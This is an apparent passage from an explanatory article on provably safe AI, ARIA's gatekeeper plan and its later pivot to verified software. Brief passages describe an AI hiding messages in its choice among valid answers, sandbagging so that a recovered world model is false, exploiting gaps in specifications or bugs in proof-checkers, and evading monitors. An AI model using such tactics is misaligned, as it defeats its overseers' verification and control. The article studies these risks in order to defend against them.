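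If the proof allows some risk, the guaranteed probability of safety falls by that amount too. A policy with a proved 2% risk over 1,000 steps, in a model with ε of one in a million, is safe with probability at least 97.9%.

Justifying a value of ε is harder than using it. To be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million correct predictions in a row, or 35 days of data at one prediction per second, and conditions would have to stay the same afterwards. A capable agent tends to change those conditions, because it looks for better plans than the ones in the data and so enters situations where nobody has tested the model. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that this will happen.

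They also suggest authorising the system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This lets engineers make corrections between periods. Without corrections, the time limit doesn't improve the overall figure, since ten periods of 100 steps multiply out to the same result as one period of 1,000. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup when they diverge.

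Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a design in which the main controller has to be proved safe only a couple of steps ahead. The verifier checks that a backup controller could still recover after the next step. For example, a robot heading for a staircase might move half a metre per step and need 0.6 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres from the edge, another step leaves one metre, which is enough. At one metre, another step would leave only half a metre, so the backup controller brakes and the robot stops 0.4 metres short. The main controller can be inscrutable, but the stopping distance must be correct, and on a wet floor 0.6 metres would be too short.

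### Whether a world model solves the problem or moves it

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis and likes formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, however, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds argues that it would then be better to study the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

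Ammann has replied that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires people to write them down, so that others can inspect them and a monitor can check them. The 2024 paper argues that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a property, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

Writing the assumptions down helps when they are easier to check than the agent is, as they were in the aircraft work. The assumption that an intruder flies in a straight line fits in one sentence. Pilots and engineers could see at once that it was doubtful, and later researchers relaxed it. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a model a million lines long may be no easier to inspect than the agent. The paper's stronger claim doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds, who was not offering a guarantee. Studying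 threats directly can reduce a risk even when it can't put a bound on it.

Hatfield-Dodds also calls the weights of a large model completely intractable to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but says that the proposal only has to verify the model's output, not the model itself. This is a good reply if the output is a delivery schedule or a program, which a separate tool can check. It works less well if the output is a neural network that will control a system by itself, because the verifier then has to check a network, though it can be much smaller than the original model.

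In a later exchange, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. The complaint is fair, because Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, since nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended language, while the 2024 paper presents it as a strategy for the AI safety problem in general. But Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in saying that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. A guarantee can depend on an assumption, such as the floor being dry, and monitoring can check whether that assumption holds.

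### Modelling biology and society

Andrew Dickson, another critic, doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. One proposal is a DNA synthesis machine proven unable to make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require physically simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of one very simple cell was close to the limit of what scientists could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

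Ammann answers that a safety proof doesn't need a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each protein the virus codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. Each check covers a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The machine would refuse any sequence that failed a check, which would also block some useful gene therapies.

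Ammann is right in principle. The safe regions for ACAS X specify the limits an aircraft must stay within without predicting its path, and a coarse model that errs by overestimating danger is easier to build than an exact one. Applying the principle to biology is harder. The check is sound only if it never misses a pair of proteins that interact, and nobody can yet guarantee that. It also covers only one route to harm, so a sequence that codes for a toxin could pass. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and says a thousand years of progress in microbiology would be needed. Ammann doesn't claim that the full plan is possible with current capabilities.

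Part of this disagreement arises because the 2024 paper mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but elsewhere describes an AI that would screen out any sequence with potential for harm. Dickson's objection is very strong against the second system but has little force against the first, because a proof that a machine refuses everything on a fixed list is mostly a proof about software.

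Ammann largely concedes that the approach does not work for society, since it suits human behaviour only where individual differences average out. If a million households each vary their electricity use by 50%, independently of one another, the total varies by only 0.05%. Averaging does not help with a single voter reading a misleading message, or when households stop acting independently, as when a million of them all put the kettle on at half-time.

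The proposal is meant for AI systems that may be able to manipulate the people who talk to them, and a critic asked Ammann how one would model human psychology conservatively. Ammann would instead limit what the AI can say. If the verifier accepts only an answer that is proved to be correct and to be the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 different delivery schedules would all pass, the AI's choice among them could carry a ten-bit hidden message. This is a good defence for puzzles with a single answer, but the bits still add up, and 1,000 questions could carry about 125 characters of text. An assistant that holds a conversation can't work this way.

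Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs but not with models and specifications, and thought major help for serious threats would arrive only with superintelligence, if ever. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write the models too. AI has since become good enough at proofs to change ARIA's plans, which is consistent with both views. There is much less evidence on whether AI can help model physical or social systems.

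Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using remotely. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and accepts that these require hardware nobody has tampered with. The buyer would have less to take on trust than before, but would still rely on the manufacturer's assurance about the chip.

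### The world model inside a capable agent

A capable agent may already have an adequate world model, even if people can't write one. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices. The better the agent performs and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the recovered model must be.

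We recover the agent's model by offering the agent pairs of goals. Suppose we want to know how often a lift arrives within a minute of a call. We ask the agent to choose between two outcomes over 100 calls, either "the lift is prompt at most 60 times" or "the lift is prompt more than 60 times". A competent agent picks the more likely one. We then raise the threshold until its choice flips. If it flips at about 70, the probability in the agent's model is near 70%.

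The theorem helps answer the objection to guaranteed safe AI that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued informally that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Richens and colleagues prove that argument for fully observable environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules.

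Verification requires more than this. It depends most on rare events, whose probabilities the method recovers badly. Over 100 corridor crossings, the most likely result is no collisions whether the risk per crossing is 0.1% or zero, so the agent makes the same choices in both cases. Distinguishing the two would take sequences of about 700 crossings and an agent that plans well that far ahead. The recovered model is also a table of probabilities with no explanation, and it does not specify which outcomes are harmful. Finally, the theorem applies to agents that pursue the goals they are given. If an agent chose badly on purpose, the method would recover a false model, which would be a poor basis for a proof about that agent.

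### ARIA's gatekeeper plan

ARIA's programme aimed to settle some of these arguments by building something. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), its founding document, proposed a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. Existing AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid, together with a specification of safety and success. The AI models would then train an easily verifiable neural network to run the grid, and search for a proof that the network's risk stays below a limit. A small, separately verified program would check the proof before anyone deployed the network.

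Dalrymple, then the programme's director, divided the work into three strands, each aimed at a common objection:

| Strand | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | A provably safe system could not compete | A controller that beats unverified ones in simulation and has a proved limit on risk |
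| Applications | Nobody would use it | A working deployment in an organisation |

The goal was a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also had a political aim. If governments and companies believed that this route could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years, and would meanwhile earn more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, it would be rational for them to agree to take it, according to a simple game-theory model.

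### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main part of the machine-learning strand, an £18 million award that would have funded a single non-profit from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that a dedicated team seemed much less valuable because the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded expectations. Commercial models were likely to gain many of the abilities that the team would have spent two years developing. Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody.

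ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications in physical systems and redirected that strand to cybersecurity, though existing projects could run to their planned end. The reason given on the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, concerns the whole gatekeeper idea. The strand was meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, which made sense only if developers might keep high-risk models off the open market. ARIA concluded that the pace of progress had proved that assumption false.

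Dalrymple became a technical adviser, Ammann took over as director, and the £18 million went to tooling. In the new programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by verifying the software and infrastructure that a human or AI attacker would target.

For these reasons, ARIA no longer expects a gatekeeper to be the main way people use powerful AI, which was the point of the original plan. The reasons don't show that a gatekeeper is technically impossible. ARIA also dropped the best-funded test of the claim that a provably safe controller can beat ordinary ones in a large physical system. Some of that work may return, because Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

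The tooling strand has the broadest aims. Its theorists want a common language for models that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks, and that can represent both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that has no probability attached. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory teams, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy whose project has since closed. Other teams are to build tools that help people write and audit specifications, and a database, shared by many AI agents, that would store a theorem only after checking its proof.

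Among other things, the database would store certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller reduces the error in a room's temperature by 10% every minute. The square of the error then falls by 19% every minute, which proves that the temperature settles at its target from any starting point. For a neural network that controls a power grid, no one could find such a shrinking quantity by hand, but another network might learn one. The checker can verify it regardless of how the network found it.

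### Cheaper proofs put more weight on specifications

The case for starting with software rests partly on HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. It was led by Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA. Its engineers put formally verified components into working vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and professional attackers tried to break in. According to Ammann, they failed to compromise the verified components, which included the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart).

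The obstacle to formal verification was the labour it required. In its call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year. AI is good at searching for proofs, which is the slow part. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues in which the AI had to write a program and prove it correct for each of 12,504 specifications. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for automated checking), 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean (a general-purpose proof assistant).

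Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small program can check each step. But the benchmark tasks came with their specifications already written. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to write them, and this becomes most of the work as proofs take less effort. Suppose a project needs 20 person-years for its proofs and two for its specification and assumptions, so that the proofs take 91% of the effort. If AI reduces the effort for proofs by a factor of 100, the specification and assumptions take 91%. Ammann expects trust to shift in the same way and concentrate in the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

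An AI that searches for any program with a valid proof will also find the gaps in a specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple expects proof-checking to be much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof covers every case. However, a proof only establishes the property as written, so it doesn't help if the specification states the wrong property. Fonseca and colleagues had to disable a feature of a verified system by hand to show that the system's specification didn't require it. An AI that optimised for speed might remove such a feature unprompted.

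One example target in ARIA's 2026 call, a control plane for WireGuard, shows how much a specification has to cover. WireGuard is software that creates encrypted connections between computers over the internet. Companies that use it also need a control plane to decide which devices may connect to which and to distribute the keys. ARIA suggests proving that only authorised devices can learn about a company's servers and reach them.

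ARIA's sketch requires the property to hold through every registration, change of key and withdrawal of access, because a specification that described one fixed set of devices would miss a laptop that keeps its keys after the company has withdrawn its access. The engineers would still have to specify how soon a withdrawal must take effect, since an offline server can't receive the notice. They would also have to state their assumptions. ARIA's version assumes that the encrypted connections work and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. The theorem would therefore still hold if a criminal persuaded the help desk to issue an identity and the control plane let the criminal in.

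ARIA acknowledges this limit. It counts only attacks that send data to a system to make its code misbehave, and leaves out deception of staff, faulty settings, supply-chain tampering and physical eavesdropping on hardware. By its estimate, the attacks it counts cause 30–40% of the total cost of cybercrime, so even perfect proofs would not prevent the other 60–70%. Proofs could still be very valuable. ARIA notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and a proof can remove a whole class of such flaws at once.

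Because specifications, assumptions and lists of threats can all be incomplete, ARIA plans to pay people to attack the verified systems. The £20 million funding call provides for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify a component, and one independent "red team", which attacks it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the work from the start, so it has more than a week to prepare. Even so, if it found no flaws during the attack week, that would be weak evidence that the component could withstand an attacker who had a year.

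ARIA also invites teams to verify the proof-checkers. An AI that tries millions of proofs may stumble on an error in the checker that lets it prove something false. Such errors occur in practice, as the bug in IronFleet's build tool shows. In its call for teams, ARIA planned for the first to start in September 2026 and for the work to end in November 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA lists that call as archived and invites further blue teams to apply, but does not yet name the successful teams.
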